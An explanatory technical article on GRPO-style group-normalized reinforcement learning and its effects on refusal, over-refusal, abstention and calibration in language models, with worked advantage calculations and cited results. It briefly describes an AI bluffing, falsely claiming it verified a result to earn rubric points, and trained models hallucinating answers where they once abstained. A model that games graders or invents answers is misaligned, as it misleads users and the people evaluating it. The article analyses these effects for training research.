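# How group-normalized reinforcement learning shapes refusal, honesty and other value-laden behaviors

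## How group-normalized reinforcement learning works

Group-normalized reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training language models. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a checking program or a second model scores each one. Training then makes the responses that scored above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The best-known method in the family is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, then used it for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

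Mathematics suits the method because a program can check the answer. Developers have since used it to train other behavior. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a single reinforcement learning stage that mixes reasoning problems, agent tasks and alignment with human preferences. The other responses sampled in the group then partly determine whether a model learns to refuse a dangerous request, admit ignorance or state a guess as fact.

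### From samples to an update

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, researchers call the model the policy. The policy writes a response and receives a score for it (the reward), with no answer to copy. The update then changes the model's parameters so that each token of a good response becomes slightly more probable in its context and each token of a bad response slightly less probable.

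Usually the whole response receives a single reward, which all its tokens share. So if a correct solution opens with a boast about how certain the answer is, training reinforces the boast as much as the algebra. Over many samples, the effect on boasting averages out unless boastful solutions tend to be correct more often than others.

The policy also learns only from the responses it samples. If it answers "I don't know" to a question one time in a hundred, a group of eight responses will contain at least one such answer about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. In the other groups, the update has no example of the behavior to reinforce.

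The advantage determines whether an update makes a response more or less likely, and how strongly. Raw rewards would work poorly here because two responses with rewards of 1 and 2 would both be made more likely. Policy gradient methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, an estimate of the policy's average reward from that point. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, describe the result as raising the probability of actions with above-average expected reward and lowering the probability of the others.

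Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the dominant method before GRPO, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token, but the value model has to make an accurate prediction at every token before it.

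GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, in place of a value model. DeepSeek trained a model this way on about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses per question, and the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Later work mostly uses smaller groups because sampling takes a lot of compute. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives eight as a typical size.

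### The advantage and the objective

Suppose a group has $G$ responses, and response $i$ earns the reward $r_i$. Let $\bar r$ be the average of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The advantage of response $i$ is then

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

The top line alone is the mean-centered advantage. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards is standard-deviation normalization.

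Take a group of eight in which two responses earn 1 and six earn 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Without the division the figures are +0.75 and −0.25. Either way the eight advantages add up to zero, so a group always has losers if it has winners. (Software that computes the standard deviation with seven in place of eight in the denominator gives +1.62 and −0.54, which changes nothing of substance.)

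The model then takes one or more steps toward higher values of the GRPO objective, which for one prompt is

$$J = \frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}, \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $J_i$ is the contribution of the $i$-th response and $L_i$ is its length in tokens. Dividing by $L_i$, called length normalization, changes how strongly the update affects short and long responses. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current model's probability for token $t$ divided by the model's probability for it when the response was generated. It starts at 1 and moves away from 1 as the update proceeds. $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model at that token, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized.

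The clip limits how much one batch of responses can change the model. If a response has a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once its ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that this restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it is clipped, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is higher than any probability can go. A behavior that the model rarely shows therefore grows slowly, even when the responses that show it score above their group's average.

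The effect of clipping varies a lot between training runs. DeepSeekMath made a single update per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* reports setting $\varepsilon$ to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage. This makes the lower limit negative, so no probability ratio can reach it, and sets the upper limit at 11.

### What the advantage ignores

Adding the same constant to every reward in a group raises the mean by that constant but doesn't change the standard deviation or any response's distance from the mean. The advantages therefore stay the same, so a bonus that all responses to a prompt receive creates no incentive.

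Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the normalized advantage unchanged, because the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator grow by the same factor. This requires dividing by the standard deviation. If the advantage is only mean-centered, tripling the rewards triples the advantage.

DAPO's reward rule gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an honest "I don't know." This is the 1-and-0 scheme doubled and then lowered by one. In the group of eight, the mean becomes −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. Giving wrong answers −1 therefore produces the same update as giving them 0.

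Because of the same arithmetic, multiplying the rewards for safety prompts by ten has no effect under original GRPO. A developer who wants safety prompts to count ten times as much as mathematics prompts can use this method with the mean-centered version.

Both properties apply only when all the rewards in a group are shifted or rescaled together. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.3, while keeping 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, does change the advantages.

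A drawback of the scale property is that it turns trivial differences in reward into large differences in advantage. Suppose that all eight responses to a harmful request are bad, and a reward model with a maximum score of 1 gives seven of them 0.1 and the eighth 0.2. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, concludes that the reward model has to rank the responses within a group correctly, because an inverted ranking pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

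Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further in *REINFORCE++* and warn that the advantage will "explode" when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. Taken literally, this is wrong, because in a group of eight no response can lie more than √7 ≈ 2.65 standard deviations from the mean, however small the spread. But the ratio of advantage to reward difference does grow without limit as the spread shrinks. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, which limits this ratio once the spread is comparably tiny. If a small difference in reward is noise in the reward model, the noise gets a full-sized update, so their worry is sound on this narrower point.

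### The KL anchor

The term $\beta D_{i,t}$ in the objective is the KL anchor, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. GRPO estimates the divergence as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's. This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. PPO implementations had usually subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO puts it directly into the objective, so it does not affect how responses within the group are compared.

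*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the standard reason for a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. A reward model learns from the reference model's responses, so its scores are trustworthy only for similar text. A program that checks mathematical answers has no such limit, and the paper drops the penalty in that setting. *DAPO* also drops it, because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that KL penalties have become less common since training with such checkers became dominant. While training *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varies by domain and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

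The formula implies that the anchor also helps preserve refusal and honesty behaviors learned in earlier training, although these papers do not discuss this effect. By this stage, a chat model has already learned habits such as declining certain requests or hedging when unsure. A reward for correct mathematics does not score those habits, so if the updates happen to erode them, the anchor is the only term in the objective that counteracts the change.

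Differentiating the penalty gives a pull of $\beta(x-1)$ on a token's log-probability, on the same scale as the advantage. If the model now uses a token a tenth as often as the reference model did, $x = 10$. With DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04, the upward pull is then 0.36, which offsets more than half of an advantage of −0.58. With DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, it is only 0.009. DeepSeek-R1's training also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, after which the penalty no longer counteracted earlier erosion.

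Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general chat prompts, using scores from a reward model. Reward and KL divergence both climbed faster under GRPO than under their own method. They interpreted this as the policy exploiting flaws in the reward model. But the two methods scored almost the same on their chat benchmark, at 46.8 and 46.7, so the evidence that GRPO drifts faster is stronger than the evidence that it exploits the reward model.

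### Variants, and who uses them

Most of GRPO's successors keep the group and change one part of the calculation. The table applies each to the example above, where two of the eight answers are right.

| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | The starting point: group mean subtracted, group standard deviation divided out |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 | No division by standard deviation or by response length |
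| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 | Baseline is the mean of the other seven responses |
| DAPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | Discards groups with identical scores and samples new prompts |
| REINFORCE++ (group version) | +0.75 ÷ batch spread | −0.25 ÷ batch spread | Divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch |
| GSPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | Applies the ratio and the clip to whole responses, not tokens |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), argues that both divisions distort the update. By its account, dividing by the standard deviation of rewards gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and dividing by response length favors long wrong answers over short ones.

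RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is the older idea, and *Back to Basics* (2024) brought it to language models in the same month that DeepSeek published GRPO. Leaving a response out of its own baseline makes the estimate exactly unbiased. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the RLOO advantage equals the mean-centered advantage multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, here 8/7. A slightly larger learning rate would have the same effect, so findings about RLOO generally carry over to mean-centered GRPO.

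DAPO makes several changes besides the one in the table. It raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, counts all tokens in a group equally and penalizes overlong responses. Starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain GRPO reached 30% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and full DAPO reached 50%. Dynamic sampling, which discards groups with identical scores, was added last and raised the score from 42% to 50%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the three methods mathematically by what each does to the group's standard deviation.

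GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) does not change the advantage. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GSPO measures the change in probability of the whole response because the reward also applies to the whole response. According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026), this makes it less clear which tokens deserve the credit. GSPO was designed partly to stabilize the training of mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their network for each token. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained such a model with and without GSPO's whole-response weighting and got nearly the same learning curves, which suggests that the clipping accounts for most of the effect.

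Among published model reports, DeepSeek's are the clearest about using the method. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the original advantage, which divides by the standard deviation, and uses groups of 16, but its printed objective does not divide by length and takes the probability ratio over whole responses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the company "still" uses GRPO, but its printed advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. Its objective divides by length, as DeepSeekMath's did. For DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, DeepSeek describes training separate expert models with supervised examples and GRPO, then merging them into one model by distillation. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name GRPO alone which formula a developer ran, and results that depend on dividing by the standard deviation apply to DeepSeek-R1 as published but not to DeepSeek-V3.2.

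### From behavior to reward

None of these formulas contains a term for honesty or harm. Both affect training through the rewards, and some forms of honesty and harm are much easier to score than others.

To refuse is to decline a request because it is judged harmful. To reward refusals when they are right, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and trained a safety reward model to tell the two apart. That model scores the whole response, including the reasoning before the answer.

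Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, and a safety score barely measures it. A model that refused every prompt in DeepSeek's safety set would presumably be rated safe on all of them. To discourage over-refusal, training has to include prompts where refusing scores badly. In DeepSeek-R1's training, those prompts came from a separate helpfulness set, whose reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Each general prompt belonged to one of the two sets and received only that set's reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* instead describes a reward model that grades responses to each general prompt against criteria specific to that prompt, so it could penalize both over-refusal and unsafe answers on the same prompt.

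Abstention is declining to answer because the model doesn't know the answer. It differs from refusal, though the two can be worded similarly ("I can't help with that"). A correctness-only reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so abstaining earns the same as a wrong answer. A ternary reward separates them by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is a penalty the developer picks.

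A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. If the training data include a reference answer, a hallucinated answer counts as wrong. An essay or summary may have no reference answer, and in that case the score depends on whether the reward model detects the false statement.

That gap makes bluffing possible. A bluff is a false claim that the grader rewards but cannot check. Suppose a rubric awards a point for verifying the result, but the grader sees only the text. A response that states "I checked this by substitution" can earn the point whether or not any substitution took place. An unverifiable rubric item therefore rewards bluffing even if nobody designed it to.

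A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events to which it gives 80% should happen. Bereket and Leskovec measure miscalibration by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If an event has a true chance of 80%, stating 80% gets an average reward of −0.50 and stating 99% gets −0.93, so the average reward is highest when the model states the true chance. Accuracy can't replace the calibration measure, because a model that says 99% for everything likely and 1% for everything unlikely lands on the right side of 50% just as often as one that states the true odds.

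## How prompt difficulty changes the strength of the update

The reward determines which responses in a group become more likely, but the size of the update also depends on how often the model already earns that reward. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for responses with some property, such as giving the right answer or refusing, and 0 for the rest. Let $p$ be the probability that a response to a given prompt earns a 1. Researchers call a prompt hard if $p$ is low and easy if $p$ is high. When refusals are rewarded, a harmful request is therefore hard if the model rarely refuses it, even if a refusal would be simple to write.

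### The push on one prompt

Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ responses earn 1. Their mean-centered advantage is $(G-k)/G$, and that of the others is $-k/G$. For each response, there is a direction in which the parameters would have to move to make it more likely. The update averages these directions, each multiplied by the response's advantage. If $\bar s_+$ is the average direction for the rewarded responses and $\bar s_-$ the average for the rest, the group's update is

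$$\frac{1}{G}\Big[k\cdot\frac{G-k}{G}\,\bar s_+-(G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G}\,\bar s_-\Big]=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)=\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Standard-deviation normalization divides every advantage by $\sigma$, so the coefficient becomes $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds exactly for any group size and any model, but only for the first step on a fresh batch and with the KL anchor left out.

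*Where Groups Split* (2026) writes the advantage, with or without division by the group's standard deviation, as the mean-centered reward times a constant for the group. The division therefore changes how much each prompt counts relative to others, but not which responses in a group gain and which lose.

The expected push on a prompt is this coefficient averaged over the groups the prompt can produce. It equals $p(1-p)(G-1)/G$ when the advantages are only mean-centered, and approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ as the group grows when they are also divided by the group's standard deviation. A prompt with $p = 0.05$ therefore gets 19% (0.0475/0.25) of the push on a prompt with $p = 0.5$ under mean-centering alone, and 44% (0.218/0.5) with the division in the large-group limit.

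The 19% figure holds at any group size, but the 44% figure holds only for very large groups. The table gives the push relative to a prompt with $p = 0.5$.

| Probability of earning the reward | Mean-centered | Divided, groups of 8 | Divided, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% or 80% | 64% | 73% | 80% |
| 10% or 90% | 36% | 45% | 60% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 25% | 44% |
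| 1% or 99% | 4% | 6% | 20% |

When $p$ is 5%, most small groups contain no success, and a group with identical rewards produces no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that with eight responses per group, such a prompt gets only 54% of the update it would get with a large group, compared with 93% for a prompt at 50%. The 5% prompt would need 69 responses per group to reach 95%. In groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation raises the relative weight of a rare success by at most about 43%.

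### A refusal seen once in twenty samples

If a model refuses a harmful request 5% of the time, and the grader gives 1 for refusing and 0 for complying, about a third of groups of eight responses contain a refusal. Most of those contain exactly one. When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, that refusal gets +2.65 and each of the seven compliant responses gets −0.38. Without the division, the figures are +0.875 and −0.125. The same numbers apply to a question about an invented person if the model admits ignorance 5% of the time and the grader rewards it.

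Because $p(1-p)$ is the same at 5% and 95%, training pushes as hard to remove a behavior that appears once in twenty samples as to reinforce one that is equally rare. If the model already refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, the typical group that produces an update has seven refusals and one lapse, and the lapse gets an advantage of −2.65. The same applies to a harmless request that the model refuses once in twenty samples, except that the refusal is the lapse. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight both to a behavior that has barely started and to one that is almost reliable.

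All this follows from the formula. The experiments behind it mostly trained models on mathematics, logic and code, and none of them measured refusals.

### Question-level difficulty bias

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this extra weight a question-level difficulty bias. According to the paper, normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually with one standard deviation for the whole batch. Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each question changes the questions' relative weights, which a single divisor would preserve.

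The bias also changes what training maximizes. When advantages are only mean-centered, the expected update follows the gradient of the average success rate. When they are also divided by the standard deviation and groups are large, it follows the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Improving a prompt's success rate by one percentage point counts about 2.3 times as much at 5% as at 50%.

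Original GRPO still pushes hardest on evenly split prompts, but dividing by the standard deviation makes their lead smaller than it would otherwise be. The average size of an advantage is 1 in an evenly split group and 0.66 in a group with one success in eight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains the bias from this division by saying that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but that is true only of the responses in the minority.

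Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. In the large-group limit, the problems that the model solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would get 13.9% of the total push without the division and 24.7% with it. In simulated training with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, so the bias is fairly small at the group sizes that most developers use.

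There is little direct evidence that dividing by the standard deviation of rewards does harm. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO. But Dr. GRPO removes both this division and length normalization, and removing length normalization is the more likely cause of the shorter answers.

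### Success amplification

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the weight of a single response. If responses to a prompt are rewarded with probability $p$, then in a large group a rewarded response gets weight $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and an unrewarded one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The rarer outcome therefore gets the weight with the larger magnitude. At $p = 0.05$ the weights are +4.36 and −0.23, and at $p = 0.95$ they are +0.23 and −4.36.

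Mroueh then works out where repeated rounds of training would lead if each round found the best possible trade-off between the advantages and the KL anchor. After a round, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal

$$\text{odds}_{\text{ref}}\times\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\Big)$$

where $\text{odds}_{\text{ref}}$ are the reference model's odds, $p$ is the success rate after the previous round and $\beta$ is the strength of the anchor. (The full version adds a tiny constant under the root.) The exponential is always greater than 1, so any success rate at which the process settles is higher than the reference model's. Mroueh calls this success amplification.

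Amplification also occurs with mean-centered advantages alone, where the exponent is $1/\beta$ and the multiplier is still greater than 1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the anchor's strength depend on the prompt. The exponent becomes $2/\beta$ for a prompt at 50% and $4.6/\beta$ for one at 5% or 95%, so the anchor is weakest where the model nearly always behaves the same way. If a faulty grader rewarded compliance with a request that the model almost always refuses, the anchor would protect the refusal less under original GRPO than under the mean-centered version.

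To test the theory, Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 16 responses per question and $\beta = 0.1$. Average success on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success increased as the theory predicts, but not to the level it predicts. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is at least 20, so the formula predicts almost 100% success on every question that the model solved even once in 50 attempts. Real training takes small, noisy steps and has to generalize from the training questions to the test questions.

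The model hardly improved on questions it never solved before training, as the formula predicts, since multiplying odds of zero gives zero. The same limit applies to refusing or admitting ignorance. If the model never shows one of these behaviors on a kind of prompt, and training on other prompts doesn't carry over, the developer has to introduce it another way, such as with supervised examples.

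### The bias among groups that produce an update

Even without the division, difficulty affects the baseline. Yang and colleagues consider only the groups that contain both rewards, since only those produce an update. They prove that the average reward in these groups is too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. For a group of size $G$ the expected baseline is

$$\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

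At $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, the average success rate among groups that produce an update is about 0.149, three times the true rate. This is because groups with no successes, which would bring the average down to 0.05, produce no update, and any group of eight with at least one success has a mean of at least 0.125.

Training therefore gives too little credit for rare good behavior and too small a penalty for rare lapses. On a hard prompt with $p = 0.05$, a right answer gets an average advantage of +0.83 instead of the +0.95 that the true success rate would give, and a wrong answer gets −0.145 instead of −0.05. On an easy prompt with $p = 0.95$, a wrong answer gets −0.83 instead of −0.95, and a right answer gets +0.145 instead of +0.05.

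The problem is smaller than the paper's title, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, suggests. Yang and colleagues point out that the baseline is unbiased when averaged over all groups, including those that produce no update. In groups of eight, every response to every prompt then gets, on average, exactly 7/8 of its true advantage, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference. So the mean-centered update does not disadvantage hard prompts in the long run.

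Standard-deviation normalization leaves a lasting error. A right answer at $p = 0.05$ would get an advantage of +4.36 if the true success rate were known, but in groups of eight it averages +2.35 because no advantage can exceed 2.65. Yang and colleagues prove that the average advantage of right answers is too low whenever $p$ is below 0.5. This shortfall is also why the 44% above shrinks to 25%.

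The proposed remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy. If a group of answers does worse than this estimate, HA-DW strengthens the advantages of the right answers and weakens those of the wrong ones. If the group does better, HA-DW does the opposite. On five mathematics benchmarks, adding HA-DW to GRPO raised average accuracy from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 25.7% to 27.1% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

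Some of the gain on the 4-billion-parameter model came from longer responses, since accuracy reached 48.0% with an equal budget of generated tokens. Replacing the running estimate with a fixed threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 still gave 47.8% to 48.1% accuracy, so most of the benefit comes from giving rare successes and rare failures more weight. This weighting could help even with an unbiased baseline, so the experiments don't establish that the bias was limiting GRPO's performance.

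### How rare correct behaviors lose probability

So far all rewarded responses have counted as one kind. But a model may have several good ways to respond, and a small group often contains only the most common. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update without containing a particular rare correct behavior. If the model earns the reward with probability $\mu$ and shows the rare behavior with probability $\tau$, the chance for a group of $N$ is

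$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a curt refusal 70% of the time, with a refusal that explains the reason and offers a safe alternative 5% of the time, and with compliance 25% of the time. The grader gives either kind of refusal a reward of 1. The share of groups that produce an update but contain no explained refusal is then 35% for groups of two, 61% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. The risk is highest at intermediate sizes because very small groups often produce no update and large ones usually contain an explained refusal.

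When an update misses the explained refusal, that refusal can become less likely even though the grader would have rewarded it. Suppose that a group of eight contains six curt refusals and two compliant answers. In a simple model with one adjustable score per behavior, a full-sized GRPO step raises the score of the curt refusal by 0.43 and lowers that of compliance by the same amount. The explained refusal keeps its score. But probabilities have to add up to 1, and the curt refusal now takes a larger share. Refusals as a whole rise from 75% to 87%, while the explained refusal falls from 5% to 3.9%. (With the same step, the explained refusal would gain only if compliance were more than about 1.5 times as common as curt refusal.)

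Plyusov and colleagues prove a version of this for a similar simplified model, in which the total probability of correct responses can grow while the correct responses outside the sample become less likely. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with different group sizes and measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is right. A fall in pass@256 means the model has stopped finding some solutions it used to find occasionally.

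| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

GRPO with groups of eight left the model worse at finding rare solutions than it was before training, while both smaller and larger groups did better. This fits the calculation but does not prove that missed behaviors caused the loss. In a maze task, pass@256 also got worse even though each prompt had only one correct path, so the model had no alternative solution to lose.

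F-GRPO gives less weight to groups with more successes by multiplying each group's advantages by $(1-k/N)^\gamma$, where $k$ of the group's $N$ responses succeed and $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. Across nine combinations of model and training method, this raised pass@256 on mathematics by an average of 3.9 points.

Simpler changes to plain GRPO also helped. Lowering the learning rate raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.2%, and adding a KL penalty raised it to 72.0%, more than F-GRPO achieved. F-GRPO did better than either change on tasks outside mathematics. The KL result supports the idea that the KL anchor can preserve uncommon behavior that the reward doesn't single out.

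In safety training, F-GRPO's weighting protects rare ways of refusing well, but it also slows the correction of rare harmful answers. In a group with seven refusals and one harmful answer, it shrinks the harmful answer's advantage from −2.65 to −0.94.

### Whether to keep the division

The usual argument for standard-deviation normalization is that it keeps step sizes stable. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the root mean square of the advantages exactly 1 in every group that produces an update. Mroueh cites earlier work on PPO that found normalized advantages important for stable training. But PPO implementations typically normalize over a batch, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out, so the earlier work is not evidence for dividing by each group's own standard deviation.

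The stability argument is also weak for two-valued rewards, because without the division the root mean square advantage in a group of eight varies only between 0.33 and 0.5. The argument is stronger for reward models with graded scores. If scores for one prompt vary by 0.02 and scores for another vary by 0.8, the second prompt dominates the mean-centered update for no good reason. Dividing corrects this but also enlarges differences that are only noise.

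Another argument is that dividing by the standard deviation helps with the hardest prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, for 150 steps. The quarter that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of that lead is probably due to faster learning, because the standard deviation of a two-valued reward is never more than 0.5. Dividing by it therefore at least doubles every step, and they describe no change to the learning rate to compensate. The simulation also lets each prompt improve without affecting the others, which a real model can't do.

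However, dividing by the group's standard deviation means that training optimizes something other than average success, and in some reward schemes the size of a penalty has no effect. The division also gives more weight to prompts where grading errors matter most. If a model always complies with a request but the grader mistakes one compliant answer in twenty for a refusal, the prompt looks the same as one with a 5% refusal rate. The mistaken answer then gets an advantage of +2.65 in a typical group.

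Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation depends on what the developer wants. Mean-centered advantages without the division suit a developer who wants the highest average success rate, where a percentage point counts equally on every prompt. For refusals of dangerous requests, going from 95% to 99% may matter more than going from 50% to 54%, and the division gives more weight to improvements near 100%. Larger groups strengthen this effect and are also more likely to include a rare lapse.

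## What "I don't know" earns against the other answers in its group

Under a correctness-only reward, an abstention earns 0, the lowest reward available. The group's average can't be lower than that, so an abstention's advantage is never positive.

In the earlier group of eight with two right answers, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" would leave its advantage under original GRPO at −0.58, the same as the other wrong answers. If the other seven answers are right, an abstention gets −2.65. If no answer in the group is right, every advantage is 0, so an honest abstention gets the same advantage as seven invented answers. Training therefore makes abstention less likely on questions the model sometimes gets right and has no direct effect on it elsewhere.

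Suppose a model answers a question correctly only 5% of the time. In the third of groups of eight that contain a right answer, any abstention gets a negative advantage, and the other two thirds produce no update. Abstaining earns no credit here, even though almost every attempt at the question fails. (Its probability can still rise indirectly when an update makes a common wrong answer less likely.)

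The words "I don't know" are also much the same on every question, so a model that learns to avoid them on questions it could have answered may well avoid them on questions it couldn't. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions don't counteract this, because they never make abstention more likely. This inference from the formula predicts that training on solvable problems will reduce abstention on unsolvable ones.

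### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured this side effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward based only on correctness. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems missing a necessary number.

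All four models abstained less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from abstaining on 30% of unanswerable word problems to 8%, and the other three ended at 0% or 1%. Song and colleagues call this loss a "hallucination tax" because the trained models invent answers to these questions.

They used PPO, so the baseline came from a value model and the group arithmetic doesn't apply directly. But the expected reward is never below 0, so if the value model estimates it accurately, an abstention again gets an advantage of 0 or less.

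To restore abstention, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, for instance by deleting a condition. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. The table compares training without and with the replacement.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable word problems | Abstention on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
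|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but at 30% it abstained on an average of about 90% of unanswerable questions. That would make sense if it rarely sampled "I don't know" at first and needed more chances to earn the reward. Larger shares lowered accuracy on solvable problems. With half the problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 36% to 25%.

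In mathematics, the two larger Qwen models and Llama clearly learned to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, since they still solved most of GSM8K. The factual result is harder to interpret because all 1,032 factual questions were unanswerable and the answerable tests covered only mathematics and physics. Song and colleagues take the result as evidence that the models recognize the boundaries of their own knowledge, but a model that had learned to abstain from every factual question would have scored 100%.

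The reward also teaches something narrower than admitting ignorance, because it favors abstaining only when the question itself is defective. On a sound problem that the model can't solve, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

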